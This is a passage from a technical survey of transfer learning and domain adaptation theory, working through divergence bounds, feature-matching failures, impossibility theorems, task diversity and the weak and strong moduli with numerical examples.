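All tasks on the circle have the same inputs, so every divergence between inputs is 0. A classifier trained perfectly on the source at 0° still misclassifies 1/6 of inputs when the target is at 30°, half at 90°, and all at 180°. The Ben-David bound correctly gives 1/6, 1/2 and 1, but these values come entirely from λ. Someone with only unlabelled target inputs would measure no difference between the source and any of these targets. The Wasserstein and density-ratio bounds would not reveal the problem either. They don't apply here, because the source and target labels follow different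 rules.

(At 180° the task distance is 0, but the joint error is 1 because it allows no new head.)

With target labels, we can estimate λ, but we have little reason to. To show that λ is at most 0.05, we would have to find a classifier whose source and target risks add up to at most 0.05. Its target risk would then be at most 0.05, so we could use that classifier directly.

Zhan and Zeng (2023), in *To transfer or not transfer*, also object that the joint error cannot be measured directly when target labels are scarce. Their bound measures task difference by the Wasserstein distance between source and target labels, which they can calculate from a few target labels. This helps when the label distributions differ, but it would not help on the circle, where labels have the same distribution for every task.

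Ben-David and colleagues write that when λ is large, we cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training only on the source. They consider a small λ the most relevant case for domain adaptation. This is reasonable for tasks such as spam filtering, where users largely agree on what counts as spam, but that agreement is an assumption about the labels, and low divergence is not evidence for it.

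### Making source and target features look alike

The bound suggests training a network to keep its source risk low while learning features that have the same distribution on source and target. Doing both makes the first two terms of the bound small. In adversarial versions of this method, a second network learns to tell source features from target features, and the first learns features that prevent this.

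Zhao and colleagues show how this can fail. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either task, so λ is 0.

Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the source label is 1 in the upper half of this interval, while the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any prediction for a given feature is wrong on exactly one of the tasks, so a classifier's source and target risks always sum to 1, and a classifier with zero source risk has a target risk of 1.

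Without the new features, the worst possible target risk is lower. If the classifiers are intervals, one that is perfect on the source has to start at −1/2 but can end anywhere above 0, so its target risk lies between 0 and 1/2, depending on where it ends.

The theorem still holds, and the bound's total does not change. With the original inputs, half the divergence is 1 and λ is 0. With the new features, half the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. The representation has replaced the divergence, which we can measure, with an equal increase in λ, which we can't.

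Replacing each target input x with 2 − x would have worked perfectly. This representation also makes the features uniform between 0 and 1, but it puts target label 1 in the upper half, as on the source. Both representations have zero divergence and allow zero source risk, so a learner can't tell from the source labels and target inputs which one is better.

Differences in label frequencies cause a problem similar to the one in the example. If features have the same distribution on both tasks, a classifier that uses them outputs 1 equally often on both, so its source and target risks add up to at least the difference between the tasks in how often the label is 1. If 10% of source emails and 90% of target emails are spam, a filter with matched features and no source errors flags 10% of target emails and misclassifies at least 80% of all target emails. Zhao and colleagues prove an information-theoretic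 lower bound of this kind. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case in which matching features does worse than random guessing, although ordinary training on the source transfers well.

Feature matching has worked in many applications, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Discarding details that distinguish the source from the target, such as the background of a photograph, may not harm the prediction. But for the method to succeed reliably, some representation has to match the two distributions and still allow the best predictions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls this assumption strong and necessary, but not sufficient. In Zhao and colleagues' example, such a representation exists, but training may still find the wrong one.

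### Impossibility results

Perhaps a cleverer method could avoid these failures. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions any learner without target labels would need. Redko and colleagues set out two of their theorems:

- Covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough without a small divergence.
- Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough without a small joint error.

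In each case, for every learner and any amount of source and unlabelled target data, there is a pair of tasks that meets the assumptions and on which the learner's target risk is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

An example with two points on a line shows why the first theorem holds. The classifiers are thresholds that output 1 below some value and 0 above it. Every source input is at 0.2 and has label 1, and every target input is at 0.8. If the target label is 1, a threshold at 0.9 classifies both tasks correctly, and if the target label is 0, a threshold at 0.5 does. So λ is 0 in both cases, and covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both tasks. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so whatever it predicts at 0.8 is wrong in one of them.

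The example for the second theorem has 100 points on a line, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. Target points have label 1 and source points have label 0. Any interval contains almost equally many of each, so half the divergence is only 0.02. Yet every threshold that labels all source points correctly is wrong on at least 98% of target points, and λ is 0.98. If the target labels were 0 instead, always predicting 0 would make no errors, and the learner would again be unable to tell which case it was in.

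Redko and colleagues conclude that a small divergence and a small joint error are both necessary, and that covariate shift cannot replace either. They are necessary in the sense that if we drop either assumption, no learner succeeds on every pair of tasks. Transfer may still succeed on some pairs with a large divergence.

### Assumptions that make adaptation possible

The usual approach is to assume more about the inputs or the labels. If every target input can also occur in the source and covariate shift holds, the learner can weight each source example by the ratio of target to source input density, which makes the weighted source risk equal to the target risk.

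Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, with a risk of 0.1, but it gets every target input wrong. Weighting keeps only the source examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the learner moves the threshold to 1 and gets every target input right. (The density-ratio bound does not apply to the unweighted learner here, because no threshold is right everywhere on the source.)

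This depends entirely on covariate shift. If target inputs between 0.9 and 1 had label 0 instead, the ordinary threshold at 0.7 would classify them all correctly and the weighted one would misclassify them all. (Redko and colleagues print 1 as the target label here, but the error rates they give fit a label of 0.) In both cases, weighting reduces the half-divergence term from 0.9 to 0, but in the second it also raises the joint error to 1.

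Unlabelled target inputs can be essential even when source and target overlap. In a one-dimensional version of an example in Redko and colleagues' survey, the source has equal numbers of inputs at −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1. The target has equal numbers at 0 and at one of the two ends. A single threshold, in either direction, can't fit all three points, but it can fit 0 and either end. A learner that chooses a threshold from source data alone may therefore be wrong on half the target inputs, however many source labels it has. A few unlabelled target inputs show which end the threshold must fit.

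Another common assumption is that labels do not change between nearby inputs, which rules out the alternating points. But a learner may still need a great deal of data under assumptions of this kind. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) show that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect target classifier. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which often cost much less than labels.

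Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a learner that has some target labels and minimises a weighted average of source and target error. Under their bound, source data stop being worth using once the number of target labels reaches the VC dimension divided by A², where A is the sum of half the estimated divergence, its sampling error and λ. For a VC dimension of 10, that is 1,000 labels if A = 0.1 and about 110 if A = 0.3. Applying this rule still requires a guess at λ.

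### A large divergence can accompany good transfer

The divergence can also be misleadingly large for a good source. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) give an example with thresholds, where source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label changes at 1/2 in both tasks.

If the learner sets its threshold t between 0 and 1, it misclassifies a fraction |t − 1/2| of target inputs and half that fraction of source inputs. If t is above 1, the target risk is 1/2 and the source risk is at least 1/4. Excess target risk is therefore at most twice excess source risk, and enough source data will reduce it to 0.

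Hanneke and Kpotufe compute a divergence by fixing one classifier at the true threshold and varying the other. The largest difference between source and target is then 1/4, reached when the second threshold is 0, 1 or 2. Their paper gives this second threshold as 1/2, but the two classifiers are identical there, so the difference is 0. A bound that adds this divergence to the source risk is always at least 1/4. The divergence approaches 1/2 as the true threshold approaches 0.

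Ben-David and colleagues' definition lets both classifiers vary, which makes the bound looser. Thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on every target input but on only half of the source inputs, so half the divergence is 1/2. The bound on target error is therefore at least 1/2 however much source data there is, even though λ is 0. This is vacuous because the target's two classes are equally common, so always predicting the same class also gives an error of 1/2.

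A learner with a source risk of 0.01 can have a target risk of at most 0.02. The measures give the following limits on its target risk.

| Measure | Value | Limit on target risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Half the H-delta-H divergence | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Y-discrepancy | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Y-discrepancy, localised to source risk up to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Density ratio | 2 | 0.02 |

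The first three measures are loose because they count disagreements that a learner with enough source data would never produce. For example, a threshold at 1 has a source risk of 1/4, so a learner could rule it out with a modest source sample.

Localisation solves the problem here, but not in every case. In the earlier example of super-transfer, where source inputs cluster around the true threshold, a source risk of 0.01 meant a target risk of only 0.0002. The localised Y-discrepancy is about 0.01, so the bound on the target risk is 0.02, a hundred times the actual risk. The bound is this loose because the discrepancy measures the size of the gap between the two risks but not which is larger.

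The measures also differ on the earlier example of two spheres with the same centre, where source and target inputs do not overlap. The predictions of linear classifiers through that centre do not depend on an input's distance from it, so the H-delta-H divergence is rightly 0. Total variation, however, is at its maximum of 1, and density ratios are undefined.

The divergence of 0 depends on the class of classifiers. Suppose the circles have radius √2 and 1.6, and we also allow lines that miss the centre. Draw two parallel lines on opposite sides of the smaller circle, just outside it. The two regions beyond these lines contain 31% of target inputs and no source inputs, so half the divergence is at least 0.31, even though the best classifier for each task still passes through the centre.

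## When many source tasks together cover the target task

Another line of theory assumes that one representation is best for every task, source and target alike. Learning from the source tasks together then requires no compromise between them, however they are weighted. The remaining danger is that the source tasks use only part of the shared representation, so training on them does not require learning the rest.

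To see this, we extend the circle to three dimensions. Let the inputs lie uniformly on a sphere of radius √3, so that each coordinate again has mean 0 and variance 1. Each task still has a direction u(α), now in the horizontal plane, and its label is u(α)·x. A representation keeps the two coordinates of x within some plane through the centre, and a head combines them linearly. The horizontal plane gives zero risk on every task. For any other plane, the best-head risk is the squared length of the component of u(α) perpendicular to that plane.

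With a single source at 0°, every plane that contains the 0° direction has zero source risk. One of these planes is vertical and gives a target at 90° a risk of 1, so the task distance is 1 even though all tasks share a representation. Adding a second source at any angle other than 180° reduces the distance to 0, because only the horizontal plane contains both directions.

With finite data, however, the angle between the sources matters a lot. If the sources are at −5° and 5° and training finds a plane tilted by 45° around the 0° direction, each source has a risk of 0.004, but a target at 90° has a risk of 0.5.

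### Defining task diversity

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, give a general definition of how well a set of sources protects against this. They assume that all tasks have the same input distribution and that a single representation φ* in Φ, with a suitable head for each task, generates all the labels up to noise. For any other representation φ, let e(φ) be its average excess best-head risk over the T sources. The sources are (ν, ε)-diverse over a set of possible targets if, for every φ in Φ,

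largest excess best-head risk of φ on any of these targets ≤ e(φ)/ν + ε.

With ε = 0, this is the transferability condition with ρ = 1 and C = 1/ν, for all the targets at once. A representation with no excess source risk has excess target risk of at most ε, so ε also limits the task distance. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, show that with a single source and ε = 0, no positive ν works if even one source-optimal representation is not optimal for the target.

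For two-stage training with n examples per source and n_0 target labels, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the excess target risk, up to constants and logarithms, by

(1/ν) · √( c_Φ/(nT) + c_F/n ) + √( c_F/n_0 ) + ε,

where c_Φ and c_F measure the complexity of the representations and the heads. This has the same form as Chen and colleagues' bound for ρ = 1, with ε in place of the task distance.

Earlier theory assumed instead that the tasks are drawn at random from some distribution. Du and colleagues explain that the guarantee then contains a term of order 1/√T, because T random tasks may represent the distribution poorly. More data per task cannot remove this term, and with 25 sources, 1/√T is 0.2. Diversity is a condition on the particular source tasks, so the term disappears and all nT source examples help to learn the representation.

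### Diversity as an eigenvalue

For linear heads, we can calculate ν. Suppose that the k shared features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and let w_t be the head of source t, a vector of length 1. Average the outer products of the source heads:

Λ = (w_1w_1ᵀ + … + w_Tw_Tᵀ) / T.

For any direction v in feature space, vᵀΛv is the average of (w_t·v)², which measures how strongly the sources use that direction. The smallest eigenvalue of Λ, λ_min, is this average for the direction they use least.

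To see why it limits the target risk, take a linear representation that has learned the shared features imperfectly. The best-head risk of a task with head w is then wᵀMw, where the matrix M depends on the representation but not on the task and has no negative eigenvalues. Averaging over the sources gives e = tr(MΛ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is at least λ_min · tr(M). The target's risk w_0ᵀMw_0 is at most tr(M), because w_0 has length 1. Therefore

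target risk ≤ e / λ_min,

and the sources are diverse with ν = λ_min and ε = 0.

Two heads at an angle β give eigenvalues of (1 + cos β)/2 and (1 − cos β)/2. The smaller one is 0.5 at 90°, 0.0076 at 10° and 0 at 0°. In the worst case, the target risk is therefore 2 times the source risk at 90°, about 130 times at 10° and unbounded at 0°. The smallest eigenvalue is also what the average source risk would be if the representation had one number fewer. When two sources are only 10° apart, a single number fits both almost perfectly, so getting the second number right lowers the source risk very little during training.

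The exponent is ρ = 1, as expected when source and target share an optimum.

The eigenvalues of Λ add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k. With ten features, the worst target can therefore have at least ten times the average source risk, no matter how evenly the source heads cover the feature space.

### A target can do well without diversity

Most targets are not the worst case. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* therefore measures how well the sources cover one given target. For a single numerical output, the factor 1/λ_min becomes

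w_0ᵀ Λ⁻¹ w_0,

which is large only if the target relies on directions that the sources neglect. The next table gives this factor for two sources on the sphere and targets at various angles from the midpoint between them.

| Angle between sources | λ_min | Target at midpoint | Target at 30° | Target at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10° | 0.0076 | 1.01 | 34 | 132 |
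| 0° | 0 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

For a target at the midpoint, the least diverse sources give the best guarantee. Diversity protects against a poor guarantee when the target is not yet known. But if the target is known and some sources are close to it, spreading the source data over other directions makes the guarantee worse.

Measuring coverage for one target also helps when the representation has more features than the tasks use. If the source heads use only 10 of 100 features, λ_min is 0 and the general bound is infinite. With Λ⁻¹ replaced by a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the unused directions, the target-specific factor stays finite as long as the target's head is a linear combination of the source heads. In practice, people choose the number of features without knowing how many the tasks share, so this case is probably common.

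### How much pooling helps in linear regression

Du and colleagues apply these ideas to linear regression with d input dimensions, k shared features, n_1 examples from each of T sources and n_2 target labels. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise variance, their bound on excess target risk is

dk/(n_1T) + k/n_2,

compared with d/n_2 for target-only learning. Take d = 1,000, k = 10, a million source examples in total and 200 target labels. The bound is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 with transfer and 5 without.

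The figure of 5 exaggerates the difference. If the noise has variance 1 and the target's weight vector has length 1, always predicting zero has an excess risk of about 1, so a sensible learner never needs to do worse than that. Comparing the number of labels is fairer. Target-only learning needs about 17,000 labels to bring its bound down to 0.06, while transfer needs 200.

The bound of 0.06 is an average over targets with random heads that favour no direction. For a fixed target, the bound can be up to k times larger. Averaging removes this factor because a random head puts only about 1/k of its squared length on any one direction. If the million examples come from 100 sources, the average bound rises from 0.06 to 0.16.

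The theorem also requires at least 2k sources whose heads cover all directions about evenly, and well over d examples from each. In this example, that means at least 20 sources with many more than 1,000 examples each. Requiring so many examples per source is odd for a theory of pooling, because they are enough to learn each source reasonably well by itself. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* reduces the number of examples needed per source to the order of k plus 1/T times the complexity of the representation. With 100 sources, this is about 110 examples per source, again up to constants.

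The more general theorem is much weaker on the same numbers. Tripuraneni and colleagues apply theirs to logistic regression and get

(1/ν) · ( √(dk²/(nT)) + √(k/n) ) + √(k/n_0).

With 100 sources, 200 target labels and the best possible diversity, ν = 0.1, the bound is about 3.7 if the constants are 1. A predictor that always gives both classes a probability of one half has a logistic loss of 0.69, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the first part to 0.1 would take a billion source examples.

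Part of the gap comes from the square roots. *Optimistic Rates for Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Ullah and colleagues, 2023) removes them for smooth losses, such as squared error, when the lowest attainable risks on source and target are close to zero. In the earlier illustration with a million source examples and 1,000 target labels, this would reduce the head term from 0.10 to 0.01. The representation term for ρ = 1 would fall by the same amount, before any increase for poor diversity.

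### When tasks only roughly share a representation

In practice, the best representations for different tasks probably differ at least slightly. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* shows that diverse source tasks may then fail to help, even with unlimited tasks and unlimited data.

In its construction, k input coordinates have variance 1 and the other d − k have a small variance, k/d. Each task's weight vector is the sum of a shared part and a private part. The shared part lies in a k-dimensional subspace of the low-variance coordinates, and this subspace is the same for all tasks. The private part has length 1, lies in the high-variance coordinates and points in a different direction for each task.

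With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the shared part has length 7, so the tasks' weight vectors are nearly alike. But the inputs barely vary in those coordinates, so the shared part accounts for only a third of the variation in the labels. The ten-feature representation that most reduces source risk keeps the ten high-variance coordinates, and ordinary two-stage training learns this representation. The target learner still has to find the shared part among the other 990 coordinates. In the worst case, its error is of order d/n_0, the same as for target-only learning, even if it fine-tunes the representation.

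Training fails in this example because it makes every source use exactly the same features, even though the source heads are diverse enough to cover the shared subspace evenly. To fix this, the paper lets each source adjust the representation but penalises large adjustments. A small adjustment can absorb a private part of length 1, but absorbing a shared part of length 7 would require a large, heavily penalised one, so the representation learns the shared part. The error is then of order 1/√n_0. With 10,000 target labels, this gives 0.01 instead of 0.1, if the constants and the noise variance are 1.

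This worst case requires the private parts to explain more of the labels than the shared part does. If they explained less, ordinary training would find the shared subspace.

### When the sources have different inputs

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same inputs, which rules out many uses of transfer. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* drops this assumption. It replaces 1/ν with the product of the table's factor for heads and a factor that measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs.

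For linear representations, the input factor is at most the covariance ratio from the density-ratio bounds. If the target inputs vary ten times as much as the source inputs in some direction and the head factor is 2, the guarantee allows a target risk of up to 20 times the source risk. Du and colleagues' theorem for linear regression has a similar factor.

A nonlinear representation can behave completely differently on the source inputs than it does elsewhere. If source and target inputs do not overlap, low source risk may therefore provide no information about the target, even when all tasks have the same head. But it is enough for a fixed fraction of the sources to cover the target inputs, so the input factor can be large for the other sources.

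### Nonlinear heads

With linear heads, k sources can be enough to cover k features. Xu and Tewari prove that with heads that have a single layer of ReLU units, the number of sources needed for diversity grows exponentially with the number of features. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose the features lie on a sphere of radius 1 and each head outputs max(0, w·z − 0.9), where z is the feature vector and w has length 1. The output is zero unless z lies within 26° of w, so each source provides information only about a small cap of the sphere. A flexible representation can merge all the points outside the caps without increasing the risk on any source task, but this ruins performance on a target task whose cap lies there. With two features, seven heads can cover the circle. With 20 features, a cap occupies about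 one part in 70 million of the sphere, so covering the sphere takes at least 70 million heads.

For general heads, Xu and Tewari give a lower bound on the number of sources in terms of the eluder dimension. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) describes the eluder dimension as the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function's values on the earlier inputs never determine its value on the next, up to a small error. For linear functions, it is about the number of input dimensions, because a linear function's values on that many independent inputs determine it everywhere.

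*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) applies the same idea to tasks that arrive one after another. Its task-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which each new task rules out a representation that fits all the earlier tasks. If this dimension is small, only a few tasks can give the learner new information about the representation, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

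Nonlinear heads are much less of a problem on the target task. Xu and Tewari show that diverse source tasks with linear heads are also diverse for target tasks whose heads are deeper networks. The guarantee weakens by a factor that depends on how many linear outputs the deeper head combines and how fast it can change with them. This supports training on simple tasks and reusing the representation on harder ones. They saw the same pattern in simulations with deep networks trained by ordinary gradient-based methods.

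The theory can also apply to a single source task if it has many outputs. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 head vectors on top of one representation, and these can cover the feature space as separate tasks would. Du and colleagues note that their linear result extends to this case, with a similar requirement that the classes be diverse. Many networks are pre-trained on a single data set with many classes, so this may be the most realistic version of the diversity assumption.

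### When nobody knows which sources are useful

If many sources carry almost no information about the target, a learner may fail to identify the useful ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, study this problem for whole classifiers, without a separate representation. Their assumptions look favourable, because the same classifier is best for every source and for the target. The sources differ only in their transfer exponents, which determine how much a low source risk implies about the target.

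The theorem applies when labels can be noisy, each source has few examples and there are very many sources. A parameter β between 0 and 1 describes the noise, and β = 1 is the easiest case. The number of examples per source must be below 2/β − 1, which allows at most 2 examples at β = 0.5, at most 18 at β = 0.1 and any number at β = 0.

Under these conditions, no learner can guarantee a better rate than target-only learning for every possible arrangement of good and bad sources, however many sources there are. But if the sources are ranked by transfer exponent, a simple procedure can make the target error as small as desired, given enough sources. The sources therefore contain the necessary information, but without the ranking the learner cannot identify which ones contain it.

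A vote on the correct label of one input shows the difficulty. Suppose that 100 good sources each provide a label that is always right, and that a million bad sources each provide a label that is right with probability negligibly above one half. The good sources add 100 votes for the right label, but random variation among the bad sources typically shifts the balance by about 1,000 votes in either direction. The majority is therefore right only about 54% of the time, and no other rule does better without knowing which sources are good. A learner that knew this would always be right.

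With 20 labels per source, the 100 good sources would stand out, because only about two of the million bad ones would give the same label 20 times by chance. The number of bad sources the theorem requires therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples per source.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe cases where the learner does not need a ranking. If β = 1, pooling all the data is nearly optimal. Pooling also works if a fixed fraction of the data comes from good sources, as it often would in a carefully chosen collection. A huge scraped collection of small data sets would be closer to the theorem's conditions.

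The theorem is consistent with the results on shared representations. Du and colleagues assume that every source has more than d examples and a head of length about 1, which excludes sources that are almost pure noise. In the linear setting, a source whose labels are coin tosses has a head close to zero. It adds almost nothing to the sum of outer products but increases the number of sources the sum is divided by, so it lowers λ_min.

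### Measuring diversity

For a trained network with linear heads, the λ_min computed from the last layer's weights depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing its head weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but can reduce λ_min by a factor of up to 100. The features must therefore be transformed to be uncorrelated with variance 1 before computing λ_min. Even then, a large λ_min shows only that the sources use all of the learned features, and the target may need features that the network hasn't learned.

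*Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* proposes an estimate that includes the target. To compute it, one fits the best linear head on a trained representation for each source and for the target, then divides the average remaining source error by the remaining target error. A small ratio means that low source error is weak evidence of low target error. The paper proves that, without label noise, the estimate converges to the true ratio for that representation as the amount of data grows.

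Label noise can make the estimate far too optimistic. For the tilted plane at the start of this section, the true ratio is 0.004/0.5, or about 0.008. Label noise with variance 0.1 adds 0.1 to both errors and raises the ratio to 0.17, so the sources look more than 20 times as informative as they are.

The estimate also describes only one representation, while diversity requires a guarantee for all of them. If the plane had tilted around the 90° direction instead, the sources would have a risk of about 0.5 and the target at 90° would have zero risk, so the estimated ratio would be infinite for the same sources and target. Computing the estimate requires target labels, so it cannot help anyone choose sources for a target that is not yet known.

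Experiments often vary the number of source tasks instead. Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023) did this in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, using agents that learn to imitate an expert in four simulated environments. Their bound improves as a diversity constant grows, but they did not measure this constant, and they write that there is still no practical way to quantify diversity before training. More source tasks and more data per task generally improved performance. In the two more complex environments, which simulate a running cheetah and a walking figure, agents with a transferred representation outperformed agents trained only on the same amount of target data. In the two simpler environments, both kinds of agents performed about equally well.

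These results fit the theory, but the number of tasks is a poor substitute for diversity. A hundred copies of one task have the same λ_min as a single copy, and this λ_min is 0 whenever the tasks share more than one feature.

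## The tightest guarantee that source risk can give

All the bounds so far turn low source risk into a limit on target risk, but some are much looser than others. The next question is how tight a bound of this kind can be, and how much target labels could improve it.

### The weak modulus

Hanneke and Kpotufe answer both questions in the October 2026 revision of *Help Me Help You*. Write E_P(h) and E_Q(h) for the excess risks of a predictor h on the source P and the target Q. The weak modulus is

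δ(ε) = the largest E_Q(h) among all predictors h in the class with E_P(h) ≤ ε.

(Strictly it is a supremum, since no single predictor may reach the largest value.)

If we know only that a predictor's excess source risk is at most ε, its excess target risk could be anything up to the weak modulus δ(ε). Any theorem that bounds excess target risk by an increasing function F of excess source risk and some distance must hold for the worst such predictor, so F(ε, distance) is at least δ(ε).

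Hanneke and Kpotufe work this out for most of the familiar measures. For linear regression, let λ be the covariance ratio, and let E be the excess target risk of the best source predictor. Then

δ(ε) ≤ (√(λε) + √E)² ≤ 2λε + 2E.

The paper expands the square with a middle term of √(λεE), which should be 2√(λεE). With the source at 0° and the target at 30°, λ = 1 and E = 0.27. For an excess source risk of 0.01, the square gives a bound of 0.38, which equals the weak modulus, and the simpler form gives 0.56. The Y-discrepancy bound is far looser, at 1.05.

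The same idea applies to representations, with the best-head risk in place of the risk of a whole predictor. The worst case is then the smallest ω that meets McNamara and Balcan's condition. For an excess source risk of 0.01, it is

sin²(30° + 5.74°) = 0.341.

The additive bound is the task distance plus the transferability term. With ρ = 2 and C = 1, it gives 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, which is 0.009 above the tightest guarantee, so a better proof could lower it by only that much. At an excess source risk of 0.25, the bound and the tightest guarantee are both 0.75, so no proof could improve the bound.

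As ε shrinks to 0, the weak modulus falls to the excess target risk of the worst source-optimal predictor. The task distance is the same limit for representations. A learner needs target labels to get below this limit.

### What no learner can beat

A learner with labels from both tasks can always train on one of them and ignore the other. Let ε_P be the excess source risk that the source sample allows, and let ε_Q be the excess target risk that the target sample allows by itself. Picking the better option gives

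min{ ε_Q, δ(ε_P) }.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, up to constants, no learner can improve on this if it knows only an upper limit on the modulus. For every learner, some pair of tasks respects the limit and forces an expected excess target risk of at least a constant times the minimum. They prove this for classification and for linear regression. With d input dimensions, noise variance σ², n_P source examples and n_Q target examples, the regression version is

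min{ σ²d/n_Q, λσ²d/n_P + E }.

So in the worst case, combining the two data sets improves on using only the more useful one by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and Kpotufe found this in 2020 for tasks that share a best classifier, and *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) extended it to tasks whose best classifiers differ.

The circle shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose a learner has unlimited source data at 0° and knows that the target is 30° away, but not on which side. The weight vectors of the two possible targets are 1 apart, so any predictor is at least 1/2 away from one of them and has a risk of at least 1/4 on that target. Source data cannot lower this floor, because the source is the same in both cases. The floor of 0.25 therefore does not depend on freezing the representation.

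Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, prove a limit of this kind for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, when one of the network's two layers is known. If the distance between the tasks is small compared with the estimation error, source examples are about as useful as target examples, after adjusting for how strongly the inputs vary. If the distance is larger, even unlimited source data leave an error that only target labels can remove. The constants in the bound are small. For a squared distance of 0.27 and no target labels, the theorem guarantees an excess risk of at least 0.0027, a hundredth of the excess risk from using the source weights unchanged. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error depends on the two sample sizes than for estimating how large the error is.

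### The crossover between source and target data

For a target at 30°, unlimited source data and the best possible head still leave an excess risk of 0.25. With noise of variance 1 added to the labels on the circle, least squares on n target labels alone has an average excess risk of roughly 2/n, because it has to estimate two weights. The exact figure is 0.255 for nine labels and 0.23 for ten, so target-only learning is better from ten labels on, however much source data there is.

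The number of labels needed depends strongly on the angle between source and target. Target-only learning needs about 70 labels to beat a source at 10° from the target and about 6,600 to beat one at 1°. The number also depends on the input dimension. With 1,000-dimensional Gaussian inputs, getting below 0.25 takes about 5,000 labels instead of ten.

This comparison assumes the frozen representation already has its best head. If the learner has to fit that head to the same noisy labels, it does worse than target-only learning at six labels, with an average excess risk of 0.46 against 0.42. Using the source then gives a higher target risk than ignoring it, which is called negative transfer.

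### How a few target labels can rule out bad source solutions

The weak modulus is a worst case over all predictors that do well on the source, including some that a handful of target labels would expose. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore define a strong modulus, δ(ε₁, ε₂). It is the largest excess target risk among predictors that meet two conditions:

- their excess target risk is at most ε₁;
- their source risk is within ε₂ of the lowest source risk that any predictor meeting the first condition achieves.

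Let ε₁ be the guarantee available from the target data alone, and ε₂ the precision of the source data. The strong modulus is at most min{ε₁, δ(ε₂)} and can be far smaller.

The main example is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label on the source but not on the target. In photographs of animals, it might be the colour of the background. Hanneke and Kpotufe model this with two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, and a label equal to x₁ plus noise of variance 1. The two features are always equal on the source and independent on the target. Each predictor multiplies just one of the features by a number c.

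On the source, c·x₁ and c·x₂ make identical predictions, and both have an excess risk of (1 − c)². On the target, the excess risk of c·x₁ is still (1 − c)², but that of c·x₂ is 1 + c². Perfect training on the source gives c = 1 but may pick either feature. If it picks x₂, the excess target risk is 2, twice that of always predicting zero. (The paper gives the limit of the weak modulus as 1, but its formula gives 2 at c = 1.) If the excess source risk can be as high as 0.01, c can be as high as 1.1, so the weak modulus is 2.21.

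Any predictor that uses x₂ has an excess target risk of at least 1. Once the target data can rule out risks this large, only predictors that use x₁ remain, and the strong modulus for the same source precision is 0.01.

The learner needs few target labels for this, because with unlimited source data it only has to compare x₁ and x₂ as predictions of those labels. It picks the right one 97.5% of the time with ten labels and 99.8% of the time with twenty. With twenty labels, its average excess risk is about 0.005. Target-only learning would have an excess risk of about 0.056 even if the learner were told which feature to use, because it would still have to estimate c. Using both data sets therefore gives less than a tenth of the excess risk of using either alone.

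Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove a lower bound for classification that matches the strong modulus up to constants. The bound covers cases where the strong modulus is well below the weak one.

### When the two moduli agree

This advantage disappears when the loss and the class of predictors are both convex. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its predictors. Linear regression with squared error is the standard example.

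The proof averages two predictors, one that does well on both tasks and one that does well only on the source, and gradually shifts the weight from the first to the second. Convexity keeps the source risk low throughout. The target risk changes continuously, so it takes every value between the target risks of the two predictors. If the target data can rule out only excess risks above 0.1, some weighted average has an excess target risk of exactly 0.1 and still has low source risk.

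Suppose that predictors in the spurious-feature example may combine both features. Then (1 − t)·x₁ + t·x₂ is perfect on the source for every t, and its excess target risk is 2t². The learner now has to estimate t from noisy target labels instead of choosing between two very different predictors. Its excess risk is about 1/n, compared with 2/n for target-only learning, so source data remove about half the error, whereas before they removed nearly all of it.

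The predictors on the circle are all the linear functions of two coordinates. These form a convex class, so no clever combination can reduce the crossover from ten labels to one or two. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex class, because representing the average of two networks usually takes a larger one. A few target labels could therefore help much more with such networks than the weak modulus implies.

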